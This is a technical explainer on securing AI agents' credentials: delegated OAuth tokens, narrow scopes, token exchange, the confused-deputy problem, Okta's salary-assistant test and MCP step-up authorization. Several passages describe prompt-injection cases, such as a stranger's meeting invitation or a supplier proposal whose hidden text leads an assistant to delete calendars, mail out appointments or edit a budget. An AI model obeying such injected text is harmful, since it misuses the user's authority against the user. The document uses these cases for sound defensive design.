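# Running AI agents under the requesting user's identity, with short-lived credentials, narrow OAuth scopes and separate read and write roles

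## What a credential lets an AI agent do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in other computer systems, such as reading a mailbox, changing a customer record or running a database query, and ordinary software carries them out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents on this basis from simple chatbots, which only produce text. Nearly every system worth acting on requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that shows the caller may do what it requests. An agent can therefore do whatever its credentials permit, even when it misreads its task or somebody deceives it.

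To limit the damage an agent can do with a credential, engineers pass the requesting user's identity through to the systems the agent calls. They also request narrow permissions, let credentials expire quickly, and give an agent that only needs to read a database an identity that cannot write to it. These practices are older than language models, but they are more pressing for agents because nobody has specified in advance what an agent will do next.

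### From tool call to request

A language model cannot contact a calendar or a database by itself. Developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and the model writes structured text that names a tool and fills in the arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which the host, the ordinary program that runs around the model, then executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, which may shape the next call. The host usually adds the credential too. It can store the token and send it in a header of the web request, so the model never needs to see it.

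*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) sets rules for the service that receives an agent's request, and these concern only the request and its token. The service checks whether the token is still valid, whether the issuer meant it for this service, and whether it covers this action on this resource. If so, the service complies. The request does not record why the model made the call, so a deletion the user wanted can be byte-for-byte identical to one the model made through a misunderstanding.

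Older applications mostly avoided this difficulty because a logged-in person pressed a button and the program did what the button was for. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Security engineers use the word *principal* for a person, program or agent whose permissions a system can check. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), also define the principal as the unit of accountability. The principal that the credential identifies therefore affects both what the service allows and who is accountable for the action.

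Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The AI application connects as a client to an MCP server, which offers the tools. These are often thin wrappers around an existing API (an interface that other programs call). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. South recounts that MCP's original design had no authentication and that the community later settled on OAuth, which the next few paragraphs explain.

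MCP also adds a second credential. The assistant presents one credential to the MCP server, and the MCP server presents another to the service behind it, such as GitHub or Salesforce. MCP's authorization rules govern the first connection, but the second often relies on custom code, according to South. What the agent can do in GitHub depends on the credential in that code, which the user may never have seen.

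### A calendar assistant and its tokens

OAuth lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could not revoke its access without changing the password and cutting off every other application too. Version 2.1, still a draft in September 2026, consolidates the security fixes made since then.

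Suppose Ana keeps her calendar with Google and asks an assistant to find her a free hour on Thursday. In OAuth terms, Ana is the resource owner and the assistant is the client. Google's sign-in system is the authorization server, which obtains her consent and issues tokens. The Calendar API is the resource server, which holds the data and checks the tokens.

The assistant opens a Google address in a browser window and includes a list of the permissions it is requesting. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes what happens next. Ana logs in, and a consent screen shows her the application's name and a summary of the access it requests. She can grant all, some or none of it. If she grants access, Google sends the assistant a temporary code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.

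The assistant sends the access token to the Calendar API with each request. It is normally a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, and it comes with its remaining lifetime in seconds. The refresh token lasts longer. The assistant sends it only to the authorization server, which returns new access tokens without asking Ana again, until she revokes access or the refresh token expires. A short lifetime therefore limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but offers much less protection if the refresh token is stolen. Google offers an optional scheme that ties the refresh token to a private key on the user's device, though the access tokens issued this way are still plain bearer tokens.

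The token's scopes, which are named permissions that the authorization server attaches to it, determine what the assistant may do with the calendar. Google says the broadest of its Calendar scopes, `calendar`, lets an application "see, edit, share, and permanently delete" every calendar the user can access. The `calendar.readonly` scope lets it see and download calendars, and `calendar.events` lets it view and edit events. Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scope that will do, and finding Ana's free hour requires no more than `calendar.readonly`.

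A developer found out by accident that Google Calendar enforces a token's scope. In *The Google Calendar OAuth consent screen does not present the sensitive scopes*, a thread on a Google forum, Rain described a test application that was supposed to have the full `calendar` scope but whose consent screen offered only the read-only one. The application could read events, but when it tried to write one, Google refused with a 403 error and a message that the token's scope was insufficient.

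A token should also have an audience, meaning the one service that should accept it. Google's system uses scopes to get this effect, so an access token for Calendar does not give access to Contacts. Hardt and colleagues recommend stating the audience separately, preferably as a single service, and require each service to refuse tokens meant for another. Otherwise, someone who obtains a token from one service can replay it at a second service that wrongly accepts it.

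### Whose identity the service sees

Ana's employer could avoid the consent screen by giving the assistant a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and whose permissions do not depend on who is using it. At Google, such an account has its own generated email address and a key pair. The program signs a request with the private key and gets an access token back. Google tells developers not to run long server jobs on a user's credentials, because an organisation may force its users to log in again every few hours, and the job will then fail if nobody is there to log in. However, everyone who talks to an agent with a service account reaches the same data through it.

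In impersonation, by contrast, the agent uses a credential that makes it indistinguishable from the user. Ana might give the agent her password, or let it use a browser where she is already logged in. It can then reach everything she can and nothing more, and the logs show only Ana. South calls this a "black hole for accountability" and notes that agents working through the browser bypass the controls that services build into their APIs, including scopes.

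Under delegation, the agent acts for the user but remains identifiable as a separate actor. The token identifies both, typically Ana in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field, so the service can apply Ana's permissions and record which agent made the request. If a request passes through several services, a protocol called token exchange can swap the token for a new one at each step. The calendar token from the example is already a form of delegation, since Google issued it to a particular application with limited scopes. Whether anyone can later tell Ana's own edits from the assistant's depends on what the calendar service logs.

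The difference between these arrangements comes down to a simple rule. Treat each permission as a pair of an action and an object, such as "read the handbook". Let *U* be the set of pairs open to the user, *S* the set that the token's scopes cover, and *P* the set that the agent's own policy permits. Under delegation the agent's effective authority is

*E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*, until the token expires.

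When an agent uses a service account that may do *A*, *E* = *A*, whoever asks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grant in much the same way, as handing over part of the user's authority under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.

For example, a company folder might contain a staff handbook, a product roadmap, a campaign plan and a salary list. Ana works in marketing and Ben in personnel. Their agent has a token with the scope `files:read`, and company policy bars agents from the roadmap. In a second setup, an administrator has instead given the agent a service account that can read the whole folder.

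| | Ana asks | Ben asks |
|---|---|---|
| User's permissions (*U*) | read handbook, roadmap, campaign plan; edit campaign plan | read handbook, salary list; edit salary list |
| Within the scope (*U* ∩ *S*) | read handbook, roadmap, campaign plan | read handbook, salary list |
| Within the policy too (*E*) | read handbook, campaign plan | read handbook, salary list |
| Service account (*A*) | read all four | read all four |

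When the agent uses the service account, Ana can get the salaries by asking it. This doesn't take an unusual choice by the administrator, because an account that serves both Ana and Ben has to cover what either of them needs. Its permissions therefore tend to grow towards the union of all its users' permissions. A delegated token is narrower because it allows only what is permitted by both the user's own permissions and the scopes granted to the agent.

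A developer can put a filter in front of the service account that looks up Ana's name before each call and blocks the salary list. This may work well enough, but the file service operates independently of the filter, so a single bug in the filter or route around it exposes everything in *A*. The policy *P* belongs in the formula only if something other than the model enforces it, such as a gateway that rejects forbidden calls. An instruction to the model to leave the roadmap alone is not an access control. Leaving a tool off the agent's list helps only if no other tool reaches the same data, and including a tool doesn't establish that the agent is permitted to use it. As Zhou and Zhang put it, "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed."

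In the formula, *U* can mean either what the user may do now or what she could do when the token was created. Hardt and colleagues explain that OAuth can spare a service from evaluating permissions on every request, because the authorization server evaluates them once, when it creates the token, and writes the result into it. If Ana loses access to the campaign plan at noon and the agent's token has fifty minutes left, the agent could keep reading the plan until 12:50. This gap can last no longer than the token's lifetime, and a service that looks up Ana's current permissions on each request avoids it.

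It can also be unclear who "the user" is. If Ana and Ben share a chat channel with the agent, Ana can read the answer when Ben asks a legitimate question about salaries. South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output, which in this channel would limit the agent to the handbook. South adds that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

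### Least privilege

The case for making *E* small is much older than OAuth. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage an accident or attack can do, and leaves fewer programs to suspect when something goes wrong.

A developer can read a conventional program's code and list the access its job requires. Google also recommends requesting each scope only when it is needed, so an application that saves events asks for calendar access when the user presses "Add to Calendar". An agent has no fixed step at which to request a scope, because the user states a goal and the agent chooses its route as it works. Zhou and Zhang observe that different routes to the same goal may touch different resources and need different permissions. For example, one plan may produce a report from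 local files, while another may send those files to an outside service.

Asking the user to approve every step does not work either. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, which might mean hundreds of API calls within seconds. Faced with hundreds of consent prompts, people start approving them by reflex, and the prompts stop protecting anything. In practice, someone has to choose the permissions before knowing the plan, and is tempted to grant more than the task needs.

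### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program with broad permissions can do harm even when its code has no fault. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to its own file in SYSX, so Hardy and colleagues had given it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's license and let it overwrite the billing records.

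Hardy finds a flaw in each of the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot reject files outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot reject everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to it. Rejecting the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody added the license. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and its own license, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

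Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and open the debugging file using only the user's authority, so a request for the billing file would fail. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and Hardy came to favour capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because the user didn't have one.

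An agent on a shared service account has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because it acts on a user's request with permissions the user may not have. If Ana asks for the salary list, the file service checks the account's permissions instead of hers, so she could get a file she isn't allowed to read. With delegation, the agent uses Ana's permissions. However, a user's permissions don't cover everything an agent has to do. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics to a file that ordinary users shouldn't be able to change, and agents have similar tasks, such as keeping a usage log. The host needs a separate credential for these tasks and must not use it for any call whose arguments the model writes.

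Prompt injection is the modern form of the problem. An agent reads text, in a web page or an email for instance, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. It is worse than Hardy's case in at least one respect, because the person who writes the injected instruction may have no account anywhere in the organisation and only needs to get some text in front of the agent. The person at Tymshare had an account on the machine and had to run the compiler. A programmer could have marked Hardy's debugging file as untrusted input, but cannot simply do the same with retrieved text, because a language model takes it in together with the user's request, as one stream of words.

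Suppose a stranger sends Ana a meeting invitation whose description contains such an instruction, and her assistant reads it while looking for the free hour. If the assistant holds the full `calendar` scope, the stranger's text can lead it to share or delete her calendars. With `calendar.readonly`, the service refuses both. Passing Ana's identity through does not help here as it did with the salary list, because under either scope the assistant acts within Ana's own permissions. Even with the read-only scope, an assistant that also has a tool for sending mail can copy her appointments into a message to the stranger, using a valid token for each service. Zhou and Zhang treat sending the data as needing a separate decision, since permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

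## Delegated tokens in a finance assistant

An agent can pass a user's identity to a service and still obtain permissions the user does not have. Okta, which sells sign-in and access-management software, demonstrated this in June 2026 with an assistant that answers employees' questions about pay. The assistant, described in Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), reached a company's salary data through a finance MCP server. Its token identified the signed-in user it was acting for. When that user was an engineer who could see only his own pay, the assistant still obtained a token for reading every salary in the company.

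The salary ledger had three scopes. `Salary:Read:Self` covers the user's own pay, `Salary:Read:All` covers everyone's, and `Salary:Write` allows changes to anyone's. Okta's group rules allowed Charlie, the engineer, only `Salary:Read:Self`. They allowed Alice, who plans compensation, both read scopes, and Bob, in the CFO's office, all three. Okta ran the same requests under two designs. In the first, it registered the agent as a service application, a registration type meant for back-end programs that call each other. In the second, the agent had its own identity and used a newer protocol.

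| Signed-in user | Scopes the agent requested | Agent as service application | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | Read:Self | granted | granted |
| Charlie | Read:Self, Read:All | granted | refused |
| Charlie | all three | granted | refused |
| Alice | Read:Self, Read:All | granted | granted |
| Alice | all three | granted | refused |
| Bob | all three | granted | granted |

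This comparison is not neutral, because Okta helped write the newer protocol and sells the remedy, Okta for AI Agents. The evidence is decoded tokens, which show what the authorization server issued but not what the ledger returned. However, Okta's support pages document the same fault in its older design.

### How a token exchange works

When Charlie signs in, he gets a token for the assistant. In Okta's test, the token's audience was the finance agent and its scopes were `openid` and `Agent:Invoke`, which let him sign in and use the agent. The ledger should refuse this token because it is meant for another service, so the assistant must exchange it for one the ledger will accept. *RFC 8693* defines this exchange as a single request to the authorization server.

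The assistant normally begins by proving its own identity, for example with a client ID and secret. If the server skips this step, anyone who steals a user's token can trade it for tokens to other services. The request then contains a *subject token*, which represents the person the request is made for, here Charlie. It can also contain an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act, here the assistant.

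The assistant also specifies the audience and scopes for the new token. A request that lists several services as the audience applies every scope to each service, so three scopes at two services amount to six grants. Jones and colleagues therefore advise clients to limit the number of services they list.

The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its policy. It can also check the subject token for a `may_act` claim, a named field that identifies a party allowed to act for the user. If the server approves the request, it returns a new token, usually with its lifetime. It must also state the scopes if they differ from those the assistant requested.

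A delegated token for Charlie's own pay could decode to something like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "acme-authorization-server",
  "aud": "finance-ledger",
  "sub": "charlie@acme.example",
  "scope": "Salary:Read:Self",
  "iat": 1781990877,
  "exp": 1781991177,
  "jti": "token-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "compensation-assistant" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, and `aud` identifies the audience. The two times are in seconds, so this token lasts five minutes. The `jti` field is the token's unique ID.

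The actor token is optional. In RFC 8693's example of a request without one, the new token identifies the user in `sub` but has no `act` claim, which makes this impersonation. Some products add an `act` claim anyway. Okta's *Set up OAuth 2.0 On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* shows a request without an actor token that produces an `act` claim containing the ID of the service application that made the request. The service-application tokens in Okta's June test had no `act` claim and identified the application only in the `cid` (client ID) field.

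### The missing check

The rules that tied salary scopes to groups were in place throughout the test. An Okta support page explains why they had no effect. When a user signs in, Okta checks its access rules against both the user and the application. When a service application later exchanges the user's token, Okta checks the rules against the service application alone and ignores any condition about the user, including group membership. Administrators therefore cannot vary the scopes or the token's lifetime by user in this flow.

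In *Token Exchange with 2 Authorization Servers*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, a developer had written a rule to block users outside a particular group but still received a token every time. Someone replied that the token exchange skips evaluations that usually happen at sign-in.

The authorization server should issue only scopes that the agent requests, its registration allows, and the user may have. In the service-application design, the server issued every requested scope that the registration allowed, without checking the user's. Because the same application also served Bob, its registration allowed all three scopes, and the agent received whatever it requested.

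The `sub` field correctly named Charlie, but it only recorded whom the agent was acting for. Nobody had compared the token's scopes with his entitlements, and the exchange had added salary scopes that his original token did not contain. RFC 8693 does not rule this out. It mentions a more narrowly scoped token as one possible result of an exchange but leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy, so a server can follow the standard while ignoring the user's groups.

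In the repaired design, Okta's identity provider (the system that signs employees in) first issued a signed grant with Charlie as the subject and the agent as the actor. This grant still listed the excessive scope, `Salary:Read:All`. The agent then took it to the ledger's authorization server, the same server that had issued the excessive token in the other design. This time the server evaluated Charlie's entitlements and rejected the whole request instead of trimming it to `Salary:Read:Self`.

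Okta credits the improvement to giving the agent its own identity, but its support page suggests the improvement depends more specifically on whether the server evaluates the user's groups during the exchange. Without that check, an agent with its own identity would have obtained the same salaries. The separate identity is still useful for identifying the agent in logs and revoking its access without affecting anything else.

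### What the ledger has to check

The ledger does not have to rely on the authorization server for everything. When a token arrives, it should check that:

1. a trusted authorization server signed the token, and the token has not expired;
2. the `aud` field identifies this ledger;
3. the scopes cover the requested operation;
4. the user in `sub` may perform that operation on that record now;
5. the agent in `act` may use the ledger.

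The excessive token in Okta's test would pass the first three checks. It would fail the fourth if the ledger kept its own record of who may see which salaries. For `Salary:Read:Self`, the ledger should also take the employee's identity from `sub` and ignore any employee number in the tool call. The model writes the call's arguments, so a misled agent could otherwise put Alice's number in a request that carries Charlie's valid token.

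These checks cannot stop an agent from misusing authority its user has. So when Bob asks about his own pay, the assistant should request only `Salary:Read:Self`, even though he is entitled to all three scopes.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's versions

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the equivalent arrangement in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. An agent cannot open a sign-in page, so a separate client application signs the user in and passes the user's token to the agent, which exchanges it for a token to the service it needs. The agent must already have the relevant delegated permissions, which either the user or an administrator can consent to.

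The resulting token has the user as its subject and identifies the agent in the `azp` or `appid` field, depending on the token version. RFC 8693 would use `act` instead. Microsoft also describes two kinds of token for agents that act without a human user. A service can distinguish all three kinds by the fields below.

| Field | Acting for a signed-in user | Acting as itself | Using its own user account |
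|---|---|---|---|
| Type of subject (`idtyp`) | user | app | user |
| Subject's ID (`oid`) | the human user | the agent | the agent's user account |
| Calling application (`azp` or `appid`) | the agent | the agent | the agent |
| Permissions | `scp` | `roles` | `scp` |

The token can also contain the ID of the agent's parent application. Microsoft recommends logging this ID but not using it to decide access, because a rule that admits the parent would admit many agents at once.

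AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added on-behalf-of token exchange to AgentCore, its platform for running agents, in April 2026. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat assistant that serves sales and finance departments and reads customer records from Salesforce. Before the agent's code runs, AgentCore validates the employee's sign-in token and gives the agent an internal token that binds the employee's identity to the agent's. The agent uses this token to request Salesforce access from AgentCore's identity service, which performs the exchange with the employee's identity as the subject token. Salesforce finds the employee's matching account and returns a token for that user.

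The agent's code never handles the client secret or a refresh token. It also cannot obtain a token for a different employee, because the internal token fixes the user's identity. Its query to Salesforce contains no department filter. Salesforce, which holds the data, performs the ledger's fourth check on every query by applying its own sharing rules and returning only the records the employee may see.

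The example is weaker on scopes and attribution. Its sample code requests an empty list of scopes, so any read-only restriction would have to come from Salesforce's settings. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), an exchanged token carries both the user's and the agent's identities. But the Salesforce configuration sets the actor token to "None", which results in impersonation under RFC 8693. A company that wants Salesforce's records to distinguish an employee's actions from the agent's should decode one of these tokens before relying on them.

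Some systems do not accept exchanged OAuth tokens. For a table in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, AWS uses the employee's signed identity token to obtain credentials that last 15 minutes and are tagged with the employee's department. An access policy restricts these credentials to that department's part of the table, and the agent's own role has no access to the table. For document search, AWS's access policies cannot enforce the department filter, so the agent's code has to add it to each query. This is weaker, since a bug in that code can expose another department's documents. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document store for each department.

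### Cross App Access

Okta's repaired design uses the Cross App Access (XAA) protocol. Ordinarily, an application that wants a user's data from another application sends the user to a consent screen there. The company's identity provider signs the user in to both applications but takes no part in the connection between them, so the company's administrators cannot see or control it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) makes the identity provider an intermediary in that connection.

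Suppose the finance assistant and the ledger come from different vendors, and both accept Charlie's company sign-in. When he signs in to the assistant, the identity provider gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement of who he is. The assistant sends this token to the identity provider in an RFC 8693 exchange, with the ledger's authorization server as the audience. The identity provider checks whether the administrators' policy lets the assistant act for Charlie in the ledger. If so, it returns a signed identity-assertion grant that identifies Charlie, the assistant and the approved scopes.

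The assistant then presents the grant to the ledger's authorization server. The server checks that the grant is addressed to it and identifies the application presenting it. It then finds Charlie's local account, applies its own policy, and may reduce or refuse the scopes before it issues an access token. Charlie sees no second consent screen because his employer's administrators have made the decision for him.

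Under XAA, two servers can therefore check the request against Charlie's entitlements. The specification requires both to evaluate policy but lets their operators set the policy. In Okta's test, only the second server caught the excessive request, so a company with a careless rule on that server could reproduce the original fault under XAA.

A grant may also contain an `act` claim identifying the agent, but Parecki and colleagues set no rules for validating an actor token or turning it into that claim. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority. Without such rules in the specification, the `act` claims in Okta's test were Okta's own addition. The specification is meant for servers in separate trust domains, such as different companies or customer accounts. Both servers in the test had addresses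 under the same Okta hostname, so the test is weak evidence of how XAA works between companies.

In October 2026 XAA was still a draft in the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Its fourth revision, dated 21 May, was due to expire on 22 November unless the group replaced it. Companies can already deploy XAA, as Okta's test shows, but details such as how it handles actors may change before it becomes a standard.

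### Where the user's identity stops

The user's identity is useful only in the systems that receive it. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* notes that an MCP server typically connects to the service behind it with an API key, an access token or a dedicated service account. If the finance MCP server used a service account, the service behind it would not receive Charlie's identity, and the MCP server would have to perform the fourth check itself.

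Other services accept only user identities and cannot represent an agent acting for someone. For these services, Microsoft's third kind of token gives the agent its own user account. The service can then treat the agent like any other user, and the service's logs show that the agent acted. But if several people instruct the agent, the problem with service accounts returns. The agent's token is also of type `user`, so a service that ignores Microsoft's additional agent fields may record the account as a member of staff.

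#### Logs that record only the user

Even when a token identifies both the user and the agent, the service may log only one of them. In Okta's service-application design, if the ledger recorded only `sub`, a pay rise entered by the assistant would appear as Charlie's action. Recording `cid` as well would help identify the assistant, unless several agents shared the same registration.

According to Okta, administrators can see in the authorization server's log which application requested a token on behalf of which user. That log doesn't record what the agent later did with the token. If the ledger records the token's serial number with each change, an investigator can match each change to a token request. The two records still won't show whether Charlie asked for the change or the assistant followed an instruction hidden in a document. To find that out, the investigator needs the agent's record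 of the conversation and of the material it read.

#### Scheduled work

Suppose Alice wants a pay report at 3 a.m. every Monday. She will not be there to sign in, and her last access token will have expired. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will not typically produce a refresh token, but they allow one where a client needs access after the original credential has expired. Okta's token exchange for service applications doesn't offer refresh tokens.

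Under XAA, the identity provider may accept a refresh token from Alice's earlier sign-in in place of a fresh ID token. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the provider then look up her current attributes, so that the new grant reflects current policy. If Alice has moved to a different department by Monday, the report should fail. The drawback is that someone has to store a long-lived secret that can produce new grants in her absence.

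The alternative is to let the agent act as itself. For this case, Auth0, another identity service, issues tokens with the agent as the subject and no user. This is a service account again, but for a fixed report its permissions can be limited to reading a single summary table.

#### Agents that serve a team

In a shared channel, one person can read the answer to another's question, and token exchange does not prevent this. A token has one subject, and nothing in an RFC 8693 request describes who will see the answer.

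The agent's memory can cause the same leak later. If the agent keeps Alice's token, or the figures it fetched with that token, and uses them to answer Charlie, it makes no token exchange in Charlie's name and no server checks his permissions. A shared agent should therefore perform a new exchange for each person's request and keep each user's tokens and results separate.

### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Suppose Charlie asks a general HR assistant about his pay, and it calls a compensation agent, which calls the ledger. If each agent performs an exchange, the last token can record the whole path:

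```json
"sub": "charlie@acme.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "compensation-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent currently calling the ledger. Earlier agents are nested inside it, with the first one deepest. RFC 8693 requires the ledger to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. It describes the earlier actors as "informational only", so the ledger can log them but not use them in that decision.

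This limits the rules a company can enforce at the end of a chain. For example, a company may want to block salary changes by any request that has passed through a web-browsing agent, since that agent reads text from strangers. By the time the request reaches the ledger, the browsing agent may be two levels down in the `act` claim, where the ledger has to ignore it. The authorization server can apply the rule earlier, while the browsing agent is still the current actor and is handing the task on. It would leave `Salary:Write` out of the next token, and later exchanges would have to keep it out.

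RFC 8693 does not guarantee that scopes will narrow at each hop. An authorization server can issue a narrower token, but Okta's test showed that an exchange can also add scopes. If successive services use the same scope names, a server can refuse any scope that the incoming token lacks, but the names often differ. Charlie's first token contained `Agent:Invoke`, which has no obvious relation to `Salary:Read:Self`, so an administrator has to decide in advance which salary scopes that permission can lead to. Under XAA, an agent also cannot reuse a grant for one authorization server at another, so it needs a new grant or some other mechanism for each further hop.

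Uber appears to narrow its tokens in this way. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a vendor's account of a design that Uber published in May 2026, describes an on-call agent that calls an investigation agent, which calls a gateway to MCP tools. At each hop, a token exchange reduces the scope and records who is acting for whom. Uber based the mechanism on RFC 8693 but customised it for its own auditing.

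Companies that connect agents from several vendors have fewer standards to rely on. Okta records at most five actors in a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent an actor across the different kinds of OAuth token, which existing specifications lack. Auth0 has adopted it. RFC 8693 lets a token carry a list of earlier actors but has no common rules for extending or validating that list from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the path each recipient can see. Both documents are individual proposals, not standards.

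Stopping a chain that has gone wrong is also difficult, because RFC 8693 does not require a server to cancel a token obtained by exchange when someone revokes the original. If an administrator revokes Charlie's original token, the compensation agent can keep using its ledger token until that token expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

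## OAuth scopes in the Model Context Protocol

Okta's finance assistant could request `Salary:Read:Self` because its developers knew what the assistant was for. When a general assistant connects to an unfamiliar MCP server, the permissions it needs often become clear only after it has started work. Under MCP, the server lists the missing scope when it refuses a request. The client then asks the user for consent and tries again.

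The protocol's developers reached this arrangement in stages, starting in March 2025 with an authorization framework built on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol change list, 2025). In June they made MCP servers OAuth resource servers. According to Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1, this means a separate authorization server signs users in and issues tokens, so MCP servers no longer have to. The November revision added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and request more later (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The revision of 28 July 2026 mostly tightened the existing framework. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization and finds nothing in them that is new to OAuth.

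### One session, step by step

Suppose Ana's employer puts the company folder behind an MCP server with two scopes, `files:read` and `files:write`, which the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification also uses in its examples. Ana asks her assistant to check the campaign plan against the staff handbook, correct any wrong dates in the plan, and then summarise a supplier's proposal that a colleague has added to the folder.

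The assistant's first request has no token, so the server returns a 401 error. The error's header lists `files:read` and gives the address of a metadata document that identifies the authorization server. Ana signs in through her browser and consents to file reading, and the client exchanges the resulting code for an access token, as in the calendar example. To prevent anyone who intercepts the code from using it, the client generates a secret before opening the browser and sends only a hash of it. The client must then provide the secret itself to redeem the code. MCP requires this safeguard, which is called PKCE.

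The assistant reads the plan and the handbook with this token. When it tries to save a corrected date, the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
```

The client now begins *step-up authorization*. It asks for the scopes it requested before plus the ones in the refusal. Ana sees a second consent screen, and the client retries the save with its new token.

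| Step | Server's response | Scopes on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant opens the folder without a token | 401, lists `files:read` | no token |
| Ana consents | | `files:read` |
| Assistant reads the plan and the handbook | allowed | `files:read` |
| Assistant tries to save a corrected date | 403, lists `files:write` | `files:read` |
| Ana consents again | | `files:read`, `files:write` |
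| Assistant saves the date | allowed | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Assistant reads the supplier's proposal | allowed | `files:read`, `files:write` |

When the assistant opens the proposal, it no longer needs to write, but its token still allows it to. If the proposal contains an injected instruction to change the budget in the campaign plan, the server will accept the edit because Ana is allowed to edit that plan and the token covers writing. If the assistant had read the proposal first, the server would have rejected the same edit with a 403, and Ana would have seen a consent screen when she expected only a summary. The assistant can't access the salary list in either order because Ana has no access to it.

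In general, if *S*₀ is the set of scopes the client first requests and *C*ᵢ the set in the *i*-th refusal, then after *n* refusals the client requests

*S*ₙ = *S*₀ ∪ *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ.

This set can grow but never shrink, so every step of a long session runs with whatever permissions the most demanding earlier step needed, unless the authorization server grants less than the client requests. The rule also refers to scopes the client previously *requested*, including any that Ana declined, so a client that follows the wording literally will ask her for those again at the next step-up. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide advises clients to remember recent refusals to avoid such loops.

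### Why clients keep their old scopes

The union rule fixes a failure that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from a test at WunderGraph, a company that makes API software. Its MCP server had one tool that listed employees and required `employees:read`, and another that changed an employee's recorded mood and required `employees:write`. Soormally connected the example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit, and the client listed the employees successfully. When it called the second tool, the server refused and listed `employees:write` as the required scope. The client then requested only that scope, dropping `employees:read`. The new token could write but not read, so the next request that needed reading failed, and the client swapped the scopes back. This repeated in an endless loop, with the browser opening for consent each time.

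The specification at the time expected servers to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server would have to inspect the client's token to do so, and that the refusal would no longer describe what the operation needed. Under the proposed alternative, servers would list only the scopes an operation requires, and clients would accumulate them. The July 2026 text takes this approach.

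Neither the specification nor the Model Context Protocol guide includes a step for clients to drop a scope after use. The guide's closest provision is "down-scoping tolerance", under which a server should accept tokens with reduced scopes and an authorization server may issue fewer scopes than a client requests. This allows scopes to be narrowed but doesn't specify who should narrow them or when.

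The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends requesting the union, and it lets clients handle a refusal "in other, appropriate ways". A client could hold separate tokens for reading and writing, and discard the write token after the save. OAuth 2.0 also lets a client request fewer scopes than the user granted when it uses a refresh token, so the client could return to a read-only access token without asking Ana again, though the refresh token could still be used to get write access. South suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, which would let a write permission expire after the save it was granted for.

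A read-only token prevents an injected write only if Ana, or a policy outside the model, must make a fresh decision about that write. If the client automatically fetches a write token whenever the model calls a write tool, and the authorization server skips the consent screen because it has Ana's earlier consent on record, the injected edit goes through as before. Even then, a thief who steals the read-only token gets less access than one who steals a token that also allows writes.

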